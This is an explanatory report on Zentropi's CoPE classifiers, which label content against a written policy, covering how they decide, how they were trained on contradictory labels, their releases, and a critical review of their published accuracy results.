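# CoPE: Zentropi's Open-Weight Classifier for Enforcing Written Content Policies

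## What CoPE is and how it reaches a decision

CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) is a family of language models for content moderation, the work of deciding which posts, messages or AI outputs break a platform's rules. A CoPE model takes a written content policy and a piece of content, and returns 1 if the content meets the policy's criteria and 0 if it does not. Zentropi develops the models and releases most of them as open weights, so other organizations can download and run them. CoPE is called a policy-conditioned classifier because it receives the policy with every decision, which lets whoever runs it change the rules by editing the policy.

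Older automated moderation uses fixed-taxonomy classifiers, which learn a set list of harm categories, such as hate speech or sexual content, from examples that people have labeled. The model's definitions come from those labels. If a platform later extends its hate speech rule to cover caste, staff have to relabel examples under the new definition and engineers have to retrain the model, because they cannot write the change into the classifier directly. Willner (2026), one of Zentropi's two founders, says in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that relabeling alone takes weeks or even months, during which enforcement lags behind the policy.

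A platform could instead paste its policy into the prompt of a large general-purpose model and ask for a verdict. That makes the rules editable, but Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues argue in *CoPE* (2025), the paper on the first model, that it is too slow and too expensive for a platform that makes billions of decisions a day. If answers are slow, the platform must either publish posts unchecked or keep users waiting. Cost is still an obstacle. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). At that price, checking a post would cost half a cent if the post and policy together came to 2,000 tokens, or $5 million for a billion posts.

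Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti started Zentropi, a public benefit company, in late 2024. It grew out of work at Stanford on this problem. Willner had been head of content policy at Facebook and head of trust and safety at OpenAI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *David Willner*. Chakrabarti had led Facebook's civic integrity product team. To address the problem, they trained a fairly small model on posts whose correct label changes from one policy to the next, so that the model has to follow the policy text.

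### One decision, step by step

The platform's software first fills in a prompt template. The template in *CoPE-B-A4B*, Zentropi's model card for its open text model of May 2026, begins with an instruction to answer 1 or 0 depending on whether the content "meets the criteria for ANY of the LABELS". The policy follows under the heading POLICY, and then the post under the heading CONTENT.

In *CoPE-A*, the card for the first model, Zentropi recommends that a policy start with an overview, definitions of terms, and guidance on ambiguous language, then give each label with separate lists of what it includes and excludes. Many platforms already have something close to this. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that front-line human reviewers mostly have no discretion, so policy teams write black-and-white rules that try to settle every edge case in advance.

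Here is a short invented policy for a fantasy-football forum, with one post to check:

```
POLICY
======
Overview: personal insults between forum members.
Terms: a "member" is anyone who posts in the thread.
Label: Personal insult
  Includes: words that demean another member's intelligence,
            looks or character.
  Excludes: harsh judgments of a trade, a draft pick or an argument.
```

CONTENT
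=======
Marco, that is the dumbest trade this league has ever seen.
```

CoPE processes the whole text in a single pass through its network. Like any language model, it then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its training has concentrated that probability on the tokens 0 and 1. The more likely token becomes the label, and generation stops. ROOST, an organization that promotes open online-safety tools, also found in its own testing that CoPE-B-A4B produces one binary token in a single pass, with no chain of reasoning beforehand.

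Suppose that for Marco's critic the model gives 0 a probability of 0.60 and 1 a probability of 0.40 (these figures are made up too). The label is 0, which is correct because the post attacks a trade and the policy excludes that. The model's confidence is the probability of the chosen token, 0.60. It is low here, as one might expect, because "dumbest" is so close to an insult.

Now the forum's owner decides that the mockery has gone too far, deletes the exclusion and adds "mocking a member's trades or picks" to the inclusions. The post and the model are unchanged, but the correct answer is now 1, and the model will return 1 on the next call if it follows the revised policy. Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) presents a tool that relies on being able to change the policy without retraining the model. The tool generates many candidate revisions of a policy and immediately tests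 each one on labeled posts.

CoPE answers with a single digit, so when a policy lists several labels, a 1 means only that at least one of them applies. Zentropi warns that policies meant to apply several labels at once will not work. A forum with separate rules on insults, threats and spam therefore needs three calls per post. CoPE also gives no reason for its answer. A moderator who disagrees has to change the policy and run the post again to find out which clause decided it.

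The model also relies only on the two texts and what it learned in training, so it cannot reliably judge whether a claim is false or a link is malicious unless the prompt supplies the facts. Zentropi has optimized it for policies in US English and expects weaker results in other languages.

### From label and confidence to one score

A label and a confidence are awkward to use as a pair, because a high confidence can accompany either label. A rule that acted on every post with a confidence above 0.9 would sweep up the most clearly innocent posts together with the worst ones. The remedy is to convert the pair into one score, *s*, which runs from 0 to 1. With *c* for the confidence:

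- if the label is 1, *s* = *c*
- if the label is 0, *s* = 1 − *c*

The forum post had label 0 with confidence 0.60, so its score is 0.40. Label 0 with confidence 0.95 gives a score of 0.05, and label 1 with confidence 0.95 gives 0.95. The score is the probability of a 1, as long as the tokens 0 and 1 together have nearly all the probability.

Users of Coop, ROOST's moderation software, get scores on this same scale. ROOST's documentation for the integration, *Zentropi CoPE*, defines 0 as confidently safe, 0.5 as uncertain and 1 as confidently violating, and its sample rule acts only on scores above 0.8. A platform can also set two cut-offs, automatically removing posts that score above the higher one and sending those between the two to a human moderator. The post by Marco's critic, with a score of 0.40, would not trigger the sample rule but might still go to a moderator.

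The share of posts scoring 0.9 that break the policy depends on the model and on the mix of posts a platform receives, so it may not be nine in ten. The operator can only find out by checking scores against a labeled sample of its own traffic. Zentropi tells customers to do this when they move from the first generation of CoPE to the second. The newer model assigns higher probabilities to its answers on average, so a cut-off chosen for the old one will let a different share of posts through.

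### Precision, recall and F1

The published results for CoPE all use three measures of how often such a classifier errs. In a set of 100 posts, for example, 10 might break the policy. The model might flag 12 posts, 8 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 8 of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of violations that the model flags: 8 of 10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

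F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier with high recall but low precision, or the reverse, gets a low F1. A model that flagged all 100 posts would have a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is only 0.18. Plain accuracy would also be misleading, because a model that flagged nothing would be right about 90 of the 100 posts.

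Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. If the platform raises it and the model flags only 7 posts, 6 of them correctly, precision rises to 0.86 and recall falls to 0.60. F1 barely changes, at 0.71, but the higher cut-off would suit a platform that removes posts automatically better than one that screens for suicide threats.

A policy-conditioned classifier's decision can only be judged correct or incorrect under a particular policy. Flagging the post about Marco's trade is a false alarm under the forum's first policy but correct under its second. Each example in a test set for CoPE therefore pairs a post with a policy.

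### The releases

Three releases give the one-digit answer described above.

| Model | Release | Base model | Context length | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A-9B | July 2025 | Gemma 2 9B | 8K tokens | OpenRAIL |
| CoPE-B-A4B | May 2026 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B (25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion active) | 256K tokens | Apache 2.0 |
| CoPE-B-A4B-MM | May 2026 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B (25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion active) | 256K tokens | Proprietary |

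Zentropi's model card for CoPE-A-9B dates from December 2024, when the company was offering pilot partners early access to the weights, but ROOST gives the release date as 20 July 2025. The model is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that Zentropi trained without changing Google's Gemma 2, and users merge the two themselves. The policy and the content must fit together within the model's context length, so a 5,000-token policy leaves room for about 3,000 tokens of content.

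CoPE-B-A4B followed on 27 May 2026, with room for 32 times as much text. Its base model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains 128 small subnetworks and a router sends each token through 8 of them. All 25.2 billion parameters must be held in memory, but only 3.8 billion are used for each token, so the model needs about as much computation as a 4-billion-parameter model.

The change from an OpenRAIL license to Apache 2.0 also matters. OpenRAIL licenses permit wide use but restrict what people may do with a model, and Zentropi's card for CoPE-A-9B lists surveillance among its prohibited uses. Apache 2.0 has no such restrictions, and the newer card only discourages surveillance.

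Code written for the older model, CoPE-A-9B, fails on CoPE-B-A4B because the prompt formats differ. CoPE-A-9B takes one block of plain text that opens with an INSTRUCTIONS heading and closes with an ANSWER heading. CoPE-B-A4B uses neither heading and takes the prompt as a user message in Gemma 4's chat format. Policies may also need rewording, since Zentropi says the second generation extracts finer criteria from a text and the best phrasing sometimes changes.

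CoPE-B-A4B-MM adds support for images and video. The operator attaches the image to the same prompt and puts a placeholder where the post would go, so one policy can cover both text and images. According to Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, the model is available only to paying subscribers, who may download the weights and run them on their own machines.

The largest change to the format came on 22 October 2026 with CoPE-B-S1, another open-weight model. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (Zentropi, 2026) calls it a "decision model". Decision models answer set questions about an input without writing any text. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Roy Gosthipaty, Lysandre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer's complaint about a double charge, where a company needs to know which team should handle it, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund.

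A request to CoPE-B-S1 is a structured record in a format called System One, which an earlier decision model, Jev, popularized. One field, the "state", holds the content. Another holds up to 26 questions, each with its own policy. Questions come in three types. IBOU's *ArseneLupinstral v1.0*, the card of another model with the same interface, defines them as "noul" for yes or no, "choice" for one option among several, and "score" for a level on an ordered scale. In Zentropi's sample exchange, the reply to a yes-or-no question is 0.97. That number is already on a scale from 0 to 1, so the caller doesn't have to convert a label and confidence and only has to pick a cut-off.

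The model generates no output tokens. The serving software takes every answer from the prefill, the stage at which a language model processes its prompt, before it would normally start to write. The forum with rules on insults, threats and spam can therefore check a post against all three in one call. Zentropi claims that extra policies barely add to the response time "when controlling for prompt length", but each policy makes the prompt longer. To limit the added processing, its software processes a fixed set of policies once and reuses the result for every later post.

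When one prompt asks about several policies, the verdict on one can affect the verdict on the next. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent, but still suggests rerunning low-confidence decisions individually before a platform takes a sensitive step. This implies that answers are somewhat less reliable when policies share a prompt.

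## How CoPE was trained to follow the policy text

When given a policy, even the strongest general-purpose models tend to label posts in line with their own safety training, according to Willner. In the 2024 talk *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, Willner said human moderators do something similar. They read the rules once, form a rough idea of them, and work from that until a supervisor corrects them. A classifier that worked this way would give the post about Marco's trade the same label under both of the forum's policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore built training data in which relying on earlier training instead of the policy text leads to wrong answers.

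### Contradictory examples

The training data consist of triples: a policy, a piece of content and a label. The same content appears in many triples, each with a different policy and the label that policy requires. Zentropi's post on how it built CoPE, reproduced in webfan.website's *Blog.zentropi.ai*, gives the example of someone using a slur in a reclaimed sense. The label is 1 under a policy that bans every use of the slur and 0 under one that permits reclaimed use by members of the group. For training, the two policies must give clear and different answers, but neither has to be wise.

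Suppose the correct labels for one post under five policies are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. A model that looks only at the post has to give the same answer all five times, so it can get at most three right. Only the policy distinguishes the five cases, so rewarding correct labels in training pushes the model toward using the policy text.

How strongly the training pushes CoPE to follow the policy text depends on how many posts have labels that change from one policy to another. A murder threat may break all five policies and a cake recipe may break none, so a model can label both correctly without reading the policy. If 80 of every 100 posts had the same label under all five policies and the other 20 split three to two, a model that ignored the policy could still be right 92% of the time by giving each post its most common label. Chakrabarti and colleagues do not report what share of their posts have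 conflicting labels.

A model could also take the opposite shortcut, ignoring the post and answering 1 whenever the policy seems strict. That fails if each policy comes with both violating and harmless posts. In a later set of roughly 10,000 examples, Zentropi made sure that every post and every policy appeared with both labels. It used this set to train a small add-on that scores text while a chatbot is still writing it. In a demonstration that webfan.website reproduces, a rant about an incompetent coworker received a final score of 1.000 under a policy against personal insults and 0.000 under a policy against threats of violence. The policy clearly affected the answer, but this is only one example, and an easy one because the two policies cover different subjects.

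### Policies with one right answer

Contradictory labels teach a model to use the policy only if the policy determines the correct label. Under a rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", any reader has to rely on their own sense of what is offensive, and a model can do the same. Chakrabarti and colleagues prefer a rule that bans calls for violence, defines violence and lists the groups. Unusual definitions are especially useful because a model that relies on a term's ordinary meaning will get the labels wrong.

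Their standard is that people who apply a policy separately should agree with an F1 of at least 0.9. F1 can compare two sets of labels even when neither is the official truth. If *a* is the number of posts that both people flag and *b* the number that only one of them flags, then:

F1 = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b*)

Two people who flag the same 90 posts and disagree about another 20 score exactly 0.90. Posts that neither flags do not count, so a large number of harmless posts cannot inflate the score.

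Few real policies are likely to meet this standard without a lot of work. Willner described a test at Facebook in which 12 full-time employees with a year of experience in the work sorted child sexual abuse material into categories without conferring. They agreed only about 40% of the time. In another case, Facebook's nudity rules told moderators to remove a list of specific things and anything else that was "sexually explicit". Moderators in India began taking down photos of people kissing and holding hands.

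### Binocular labeling

To find such gaps without having people label everything, the team compared how an AI tool applied two wordings of the same policy. They call this binocular labeling. It works as follows:

1. The team drafts a policy.
2. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rewrites the draft in different words, keeping the meaning, format and length. The team corrects awkward phrasing.
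3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that uses GPT-4 to reason through a decision in several passes, labels a set of posts under the reworded policy and then under the original.
4. The team sets aside every post with matching labels. For each mismatch, a person keeps the label that better fits the original policy.
5. The team revises the policy to fix whatever caused the mismatches, with help from the explanations that SafetyKit writes for its labels.
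6. The team repeats steps 2 to 5 until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

People then resolve the remaining discrepancies, and the result becomes the training labels.

A mismatch can reveal an ambiguity in the policy. The forum's first policy excludes "harsh judgments of a trade", which Claude might reword as "severe criticism of a deal". The post "Only an idiot makes that trade" could get a 0 under one wording and a 1 under the other, because the policy is unclear about whether an insult is exempt when it is part of a complaint about a trade. One added sentence would fix this. Suppose that, of 1,000 posts, SafetyKit flags 180 under both wordings and 60 under only one. The F1 is 0.86, so the team reviews those 60 posts and revises the policy. If the next round gives 195 shared flags and 25 mismatches, the F1 is 0.94 and the team can stop.

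This procedure saves a lot of labor, but it does not measure agreement between people. The same GPT-4-based tool produces both sets of labels and can make the same mistake twice. If GPT-4 flags a post for its angry tone, which the policy's definition does not cover, it may well do so under either wording. The labels then match, the post skips review, and CoPE is trained on the mistake as if it were correct. Chakrabarti and colleagues write as though their policies met the 0.9 standard for human readers, but they publish no agreement figures for people. They could have tested this by asking two people to label a random sample of the posts where SafetyKit's two labels matched.

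### Stricter policies and different definitions

The team applied this method in seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. They picked areas where they could find posts ranging from mild to extreme, and they worked only in English. They left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

In each policy area, CoPE's developers began with a moderate "seed" policy that had many inclusions and exceptions to adjust. They then wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing inclusions and exceptions. They used reworded text for the final variants so that all five policies in an area use different language. One drawback is that a model may learn to recognize each policy by its distinctive wording, without using the individual clauses.

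With five levels of strictness, a model could also take a subtler shortcut, using the policy only to judge how strict it is. It could give each post a severity and each policy a threshold, and answer 1 whenever the severity exceeds the threshold. This always gives the right label if each stricter policy flags everything that the looser ones flag. The post with labels 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 fits this pattern if the policies run from strictest to loosest.

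The definitional variants make this harder. For some of the seven areas, the team took each of the five policies and made three to five copies with particular definitions or subcategories removed, which gave about 15 to 25 variants per area. They did not reword these, so two variants may be identical except for a few words. For example, one hate speech policy might drop religion from its list of protected characteristics while another drops disability:

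| Policy variant | Post attacking a religious group | Post attacking disabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Religion removed | 0 | 1 |
| Disability removed | 1 | 0 |

The model has to use the list to produce these four labels, because no single severity scale can produce them all. The post about disabled people would have to rank as more severe than the other post to match the first row, and as less severe to match the second.

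That is good evidence that a model must attend to detail to do well on the data, at least in the areas that have such variants. Chakrabarti and colleagues do not say which areas those are, and in the others a model might still do fairly well by judging only how strict each policy is. Checking whether a group appears on a list is also easier than applying an exception to an exception. The researchers expect a model trained on both permissive and strict policies to handle anything in between, and this is plausible within the seven areas. Their argument gives less reason to expect good results on a subject that none of the training policies cover.

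### Fine-tuning and the missing ablations

Zentropi trained CoPE-A-9B on about 60,000 labels, each for a different pairing of policy and post. The model's small set of extra weights comes from a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA replaces an original weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner matrices, and training changes only *B* and *A*. A 3,584 × 3,584 matrix has about 12.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, meaning that *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, *B* and *A* together have only about 115,000 entries to learn.

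The rank of 16 is just an illustration, because Chakrabarti and colleagues report no hyperparameters (settings such as the rank, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data). They also report no ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient of a method to measure its contribution. Zentropi refers readers to the paper for both in its model card for CoPE-B-A4B, but the paper contains neither, and no later version has appeared.

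The lack of ablations matters more than the lack of settings. One ablation would train the same base model on 60,000 equally careful labels with only one policy per area. If that model followed new policies just as well, the contradictory examples would explain little of CoPE's ability to do so. Another would leave out only the definitional variants, to show whether they add anything beyond the strictness variants. Without such comparisons, the case for contradictory example training rests on the reasoning behind the data's design and on the finished model's test results, which also reflect the base model and the quality of the labels. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that Willner's keynote at a Stanford conference listed whether other training approaches could do better among the unanswered questions.

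Zentropi again trained the second generation, CoPE-B, on contradictory examples and on permissive, moderate and strict policies in each area. The main change it reports is that the labels now come from a "4-pass LLM-assisted relabeling pipeline". Zentropi does not explain what each pass does, which language model it used or how much of the result people checked. Four passes with one model would tend to remove random errors but could leave the model's consistent biases. The card mentions neither binocular labeling nor definitional variants, so it is unclear whether Zentropi still uses them.

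### Writing policies for CoPE

A model trained on unambiguous policies also needs unambiguous policies in use, so policy writers have to do much of the work. Zentropi's toxicity policy, published in November 2025, is a good example. Toxic content is usually defined as content likely to make people leave a discussion. In a post reproduced on webfan.website, Zentropi argues that moderators using this definition have to predict the reactions of people they know nothing about. Its example is a comment that calls someone's plan "a terrible approach" and proposes starting again from scratch. One moderator might expect the recipient to leave, while another might see ordinary professional criticism, and the definition gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

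Zentropi's policy instead covers hostility toward people taking part in the conversation. It lists combative language, belittling, personal attacks and condescension, and it excludes legitimate criticism and attacks on public figures or other outsiders. A reader can check the text for all of these. But the policy's author has decided in advance what drives people away, and may be wrong. A community might lose more members to relentless abuse of an absent celebrity, which this policy doesn't cover. Zentropi acknowledges that its definition will produce different results on existing toxicity datasets, and invites others to adapt it.

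This is hard to do with some rules. Willner says a machine may be unable to apply a standard such as "this feels creepy." Even the exception for reclaimed slurs is difficult because a moderator has to know who belongs to the group and whom they are addressing, as Willner pointed out in his talk. CoPE can apply the exception only when the post or added context makes that clear.

Before CoPE, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, recommended the defined terms and lists of inclusions and exclusions that CoPE's policy format uses. They also advised splitting broad categories into narrow ones. When a hate speech policy did not define protected groups, general-purpose models sometimes overlooked gender or extended protection to hobbyists. Willner and Chakrabarti acknowledged that policies written this way can be hard for people to maintain and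 read.

Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes how Vys, which works on child safety, developed rules on teen suicide and self-harm with Zentropi. Vys wrote one policy for ages 13 to 15 and another for ages 13 to 17, and decided category by category what each should allow. The policy for younger teens removes posts expressing active suicidal thoughts, while the broader one leaves them up with a warning and keeps them out of recommendations. The two policies therefore treat the same post differently, much as in CoPE's training data. To test the policies, Vys labeled more than 1,100 items by hand, including extra examples of the rare content that it always removes.

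ROOST notes that most platforms, especially small ones, have no library of well-tested policies. Zentropi's drafting tools and policy optimizer are meant to help, and can also flag operators' labels that may be wrong. When it opened its platform to the public in August 2025, Zentropi reported that partners without policy experts had gone from about 60% accuracy to over 90% with its automated help. Willner later used the platform to build a classifier for requests to undress real people in photos. He spent about half an hour on a first solid draft and another half hour on edge cases.

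Those gains may not carry over fully to new posts. An optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring revision will also fit the quirks of the posts used for scoring, so an operator should set aside some labeled posts that the optimizer never uses. Willner had not tried his classifier on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there.

According to Zentropi, the best phrasing for a policy sometimes differs between the two generations of CoPE, which suggests that the model responds to a policy's wording as well as its meaning. Borrowing from binocular labeling, an operator can test this sensitivity by rewording a finished policy without changing its meaning, running the same posts under both versions, and counting how many of CoPE's labels change.

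## How accurate CoPE is, and how strong the evidence is

Zentropi has published two rounds of accuracy results. The first, in the 2025 paper, compares CoPE-A-9B with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model of 2024. The second, from May 2026, covers all three one-digit models and 13 rivals. CoPE has the highest average in both, but Zentropi wrote the policies and produced the labels for nearly all of these tests.

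### The first results

Chakrabarti and colleagues kept a random sample of posts and a random sample of policy variants out of training. They then gave each model the same pairs of policy and post, in that model's prompt format. The other models included Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta of about CoPE's size, and two safeguard classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Safeguard classifiers check users' posts, or the inputs and outputs of another AI system, for prohibited content. Each of these two has a fixed set of categories, so the researchers did not test it on harm areas outside them.

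| F1 | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, public) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | – | – | 0.49 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | – | 0.52 | 0.50 |

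CoPE's errors were fairly balanced between false positives and missed violations. On hate speech, it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.93, compared with 0.97 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored low on harassment because it missed five in six violations, although every post it flagged was a violation. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, flagged far too many posts, and its precision on toxicity was only 0.33. Harassment was CoPE's weakest area too, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the topic is hard or their data were inconsistent.

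The paper names seven harm areas but gives no results for violent threats or drug sales. It also says it reports scores for each policy as well as totals, but it gives only totals. A model that handled moderate policies well and very permissive ones badly could still have a good total. The comparison was also a year old when the paper came out, since Zentropi had published the same figures on its model card in December 2024.

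Keeping the test policies out of training is a limited safeguard because some variants are almost identical, so a test policy could closely resemble one in the training data. Success on such a test shows that CoPE can label new posts under slightly altered versions of familiar policies. In January 2026, Willner made the broader claim that CoPE matches GPT-4o on "any arbitrary set of criteria".

Ethos, a public hate speech dataset, is the only clearly external test. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they also used a third-party dataset for toxicity, but they caption that table "Internal Set", and according to the 2024 card, all testing except Ethos was internal. On Ethos, CoPE tied with GPT-4o and led Llama Guard 3 by one point and ShieldGemma by two. On Zentropi's own hate speech data, it led them by 17 and 11 points. Some of that difference is expected because Zentropi's policies use definitions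 that fixed-taxonomy classifiers weren't trained on. Some of it may also be because CoPE was tested on its own developer's data.

### The May 2026 comparison

Zentropi published the second round of results on its model card for CoPE-B-A4B. The table below shows F1 scores for the three CoPE models and seven other models, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI's open-weight policy-conditioned classifier) and the untuned Gemma 4 model from which Zentropi built CoPE-B. The last column is recalculated from the published scores, excluding toxicity and violence.

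| Model | Drugs | Harass-ment | Hate speech | Self-harm | Sexual content | Toxicity | Violence | Average | Average of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-A4B-MM | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| CoPE-A-9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
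| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
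| ShieldGemma | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The CoPE models have the three highest averages, but toxicity and violence account for much of their lead. Without those two areas, GPT-5.4 is ahead of CoPE-B-A4B, and only the proprietary multimodal version of CoPE still beats GPT-5.4, by about a point. Zentropi gives no score for GPT-5.5, which other researchers were testing by June 2026.

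The gap on toxicity comes from precision. GPT-5.4 caught every toxic post, but only 41% of the posts it flagged were toxic under Zentropi's narrow definition. CoPE-B-A4B caught 85% of toxic posts, and 76% of the posts it flagged were toxic. One explanation is that GPT-5.4 applied its own broader idea of toxicity while CoPE followed the written policy. Another is that CoPE had learned Zentropi's idea of toxicity from training policies written by the same team. Either would produce these scores, and telling them apart would require a test on another author's toxicity policy with a different definition.

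Of the available evidence, the comparison with untuned Gemma 4 comes closest to testing the effect of Zentropi's training. Fine-tuning raised F1 by 0.15 on toxicity, 0.12 on violence, 0.09 on self-harm and 0.07 on harassment. It made almost no difference on hate speech, and it lowered F1 by 0.05 on drugs and 0.06 on sexual content.

The second generation is also only slightly more accurate than the first. CoPE-B-A4B scores 0.08 higher than CoPE-A-9B on drugs and 0.06 higher on hate speech, but 0.14 lower on sexual content, where its precision falls from 0.98 to 0.69. Zentropi suggests that customers fix this by writing a policy that better fits their own labeled data. That is reasonable advice for an operator, but it means the newer model applies the existing policy less accurately than the old one.

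The multimodal model's scores come from text alone. According to Zentropi, no public benchmark covers its image classification yet.

The scores for Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma don't show how well these models enforce their own policies. In the first round, Zentropi scored such models only in areas their taxonomies covered, but in the second it scored them in every area. Dropping toxicity and harassment, which the first card had put outside Llama Guard's taxonomy, raises Llama Guard 4's average only from 0.52 to 0.58. Even in the remaining areas, though, the test uses definitions that the model's developer did not choose. Its low scores are therefore good evidence that a fixed-taxonomy classifier is a poor tool for enforcing someone else's policy.

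### Zentropi's control of the labels

The training and test data for CoPE-B come from the same internal dataset. Zentropi describes only one labeling process and says the test labels were redone too. A consistent misreading of a policy clause could therefore appear in both sets of labels. CoPE would then be scored as correct for repeating the misreading, and a competing model that read the clause correctly would lose points.

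Changing the test can change the scores a lot. CoPE-A-9B was tested in both rounds, and its F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.81 on hate speech and from 0.90 to 0.77 on toxicity, but rose from 0.89 to 0.95 on sexual content. ShieldGemma's hate speech score also fell, from 0.80 to 0.71, so the newer hate speech test is probably harder. Zentropi does not say how much of the change comes from new labels, posts or policies. The 0.13 drop on toxicity is more than four times CoPE-B-A4B's average lead over GPT-5.4.

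Models often score better on their developers' own benchmarks than on other benchmarks. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their new fixed-taxonomy classifier with seven open models, not including CoPE. On their own benchmark, their classifier beat the other safeguard classifiers by more than 10 points of F1 and also beat every general-purpose model. On public benchmarks, after they removed labels that conflicted with their policy, a general-purpose model scored slightly higher. They also checked the labels behind their training data against the majority view of three human annotators, and found 88% agreement on users' requests and 83% on chatbots' responses. Zentropi has published no such figure for its labels.

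Zentropi replies that it had little choice, because most public benchmarks do not disclose the rules their labelers followed, or give only an instruction such as "label hate speech". Without those rules, a tester has to write a policy for CoPE's prompt, and that policy will conflict with some of the labels.

Other researchers' findings support this. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models check ten public benchmark sets against their own safety policy, and both models judged that about 16% of the labels conflicted with it, so a classifier that followed the policy perfectly would be marked wrong on roughly one item in six. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of several benchmarks, which similarly found that contradictory labels often reflect different policy assumptions and are not necessarily mistakes. One of those benchmarks, for example, records whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded,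 not whether a text breaks a content rule.

Conflicts of this kind might also explain the Ethos result, where four quite different models scored between 0.82 and 0.84. Mismatched labels may have kept any of them from scoring much higher. This is only a guess, because no one seems to have counted how many Ethos labels conflict with the policy Zentropi used.

The reply justifies building the test but not keeping it private. Zentropi says on its page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that it releases datasets there, but the page listed none in June 2026. Outsiders can run the open models but cannot check the labels behind the published scores. No outside group appears to have published F1 scores for CoPE. ROOST tested CoPE-B-A4B and reported on its speed but gave no accuracy figures, and Wikimedia's *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing* records that the foundation installed the model to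 evaluate it.

### Small samples and a single cut-off

Zentropi does not state how many posts its 2026 test contains, but the recalls on the model card suggest that the drugs test has 30 violating posts. In the drugs table, 18 rows share six values: 1.0, 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.83 and 0.43. A total of 30 violating posts would produce all of them (29 of 30 is 0.97, 13 of 30 is 0.43), and no other total below 58 would. A much larger set is possible, but it would normally produce some values in between, such as 0.98 or 0.95.

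The same reasoning suggests 33 violating posts for toxicity and 39 for violence. ShieldGemma's odd scores on violence, a recall of 0.051 and a precision of 0.40, are exactly what it would get if it flagged five posts and two were among the 39 violations. These totals are inferences, not figures from Zentropi.

If they are right, the scores in those areas are imprecise. CoPE-B-A4B's recall of 0.90 on drugs would mean it caught 27 of 30 violations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.97. One more post caught or missed would change recall by more than three percentage points. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of safeguards, uses 100 harmful items per category and reports confidence intervals. Even with that many items, a detection rate of 85% has an interval from 77% to 91%.

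Averaging over seven areas removes some of this noise. If each area's F1 had a standard error of 0.05, which is plausible for sets this small, the standard error of the average would be about 0.02. CoPE-B-A4B's lead of 0.03 over GPT-5.4 could then be due to chance. A post-by-post comparison would be more precise, because all the models labeled the same posts, but Zentropi has not released the models' individual answers.

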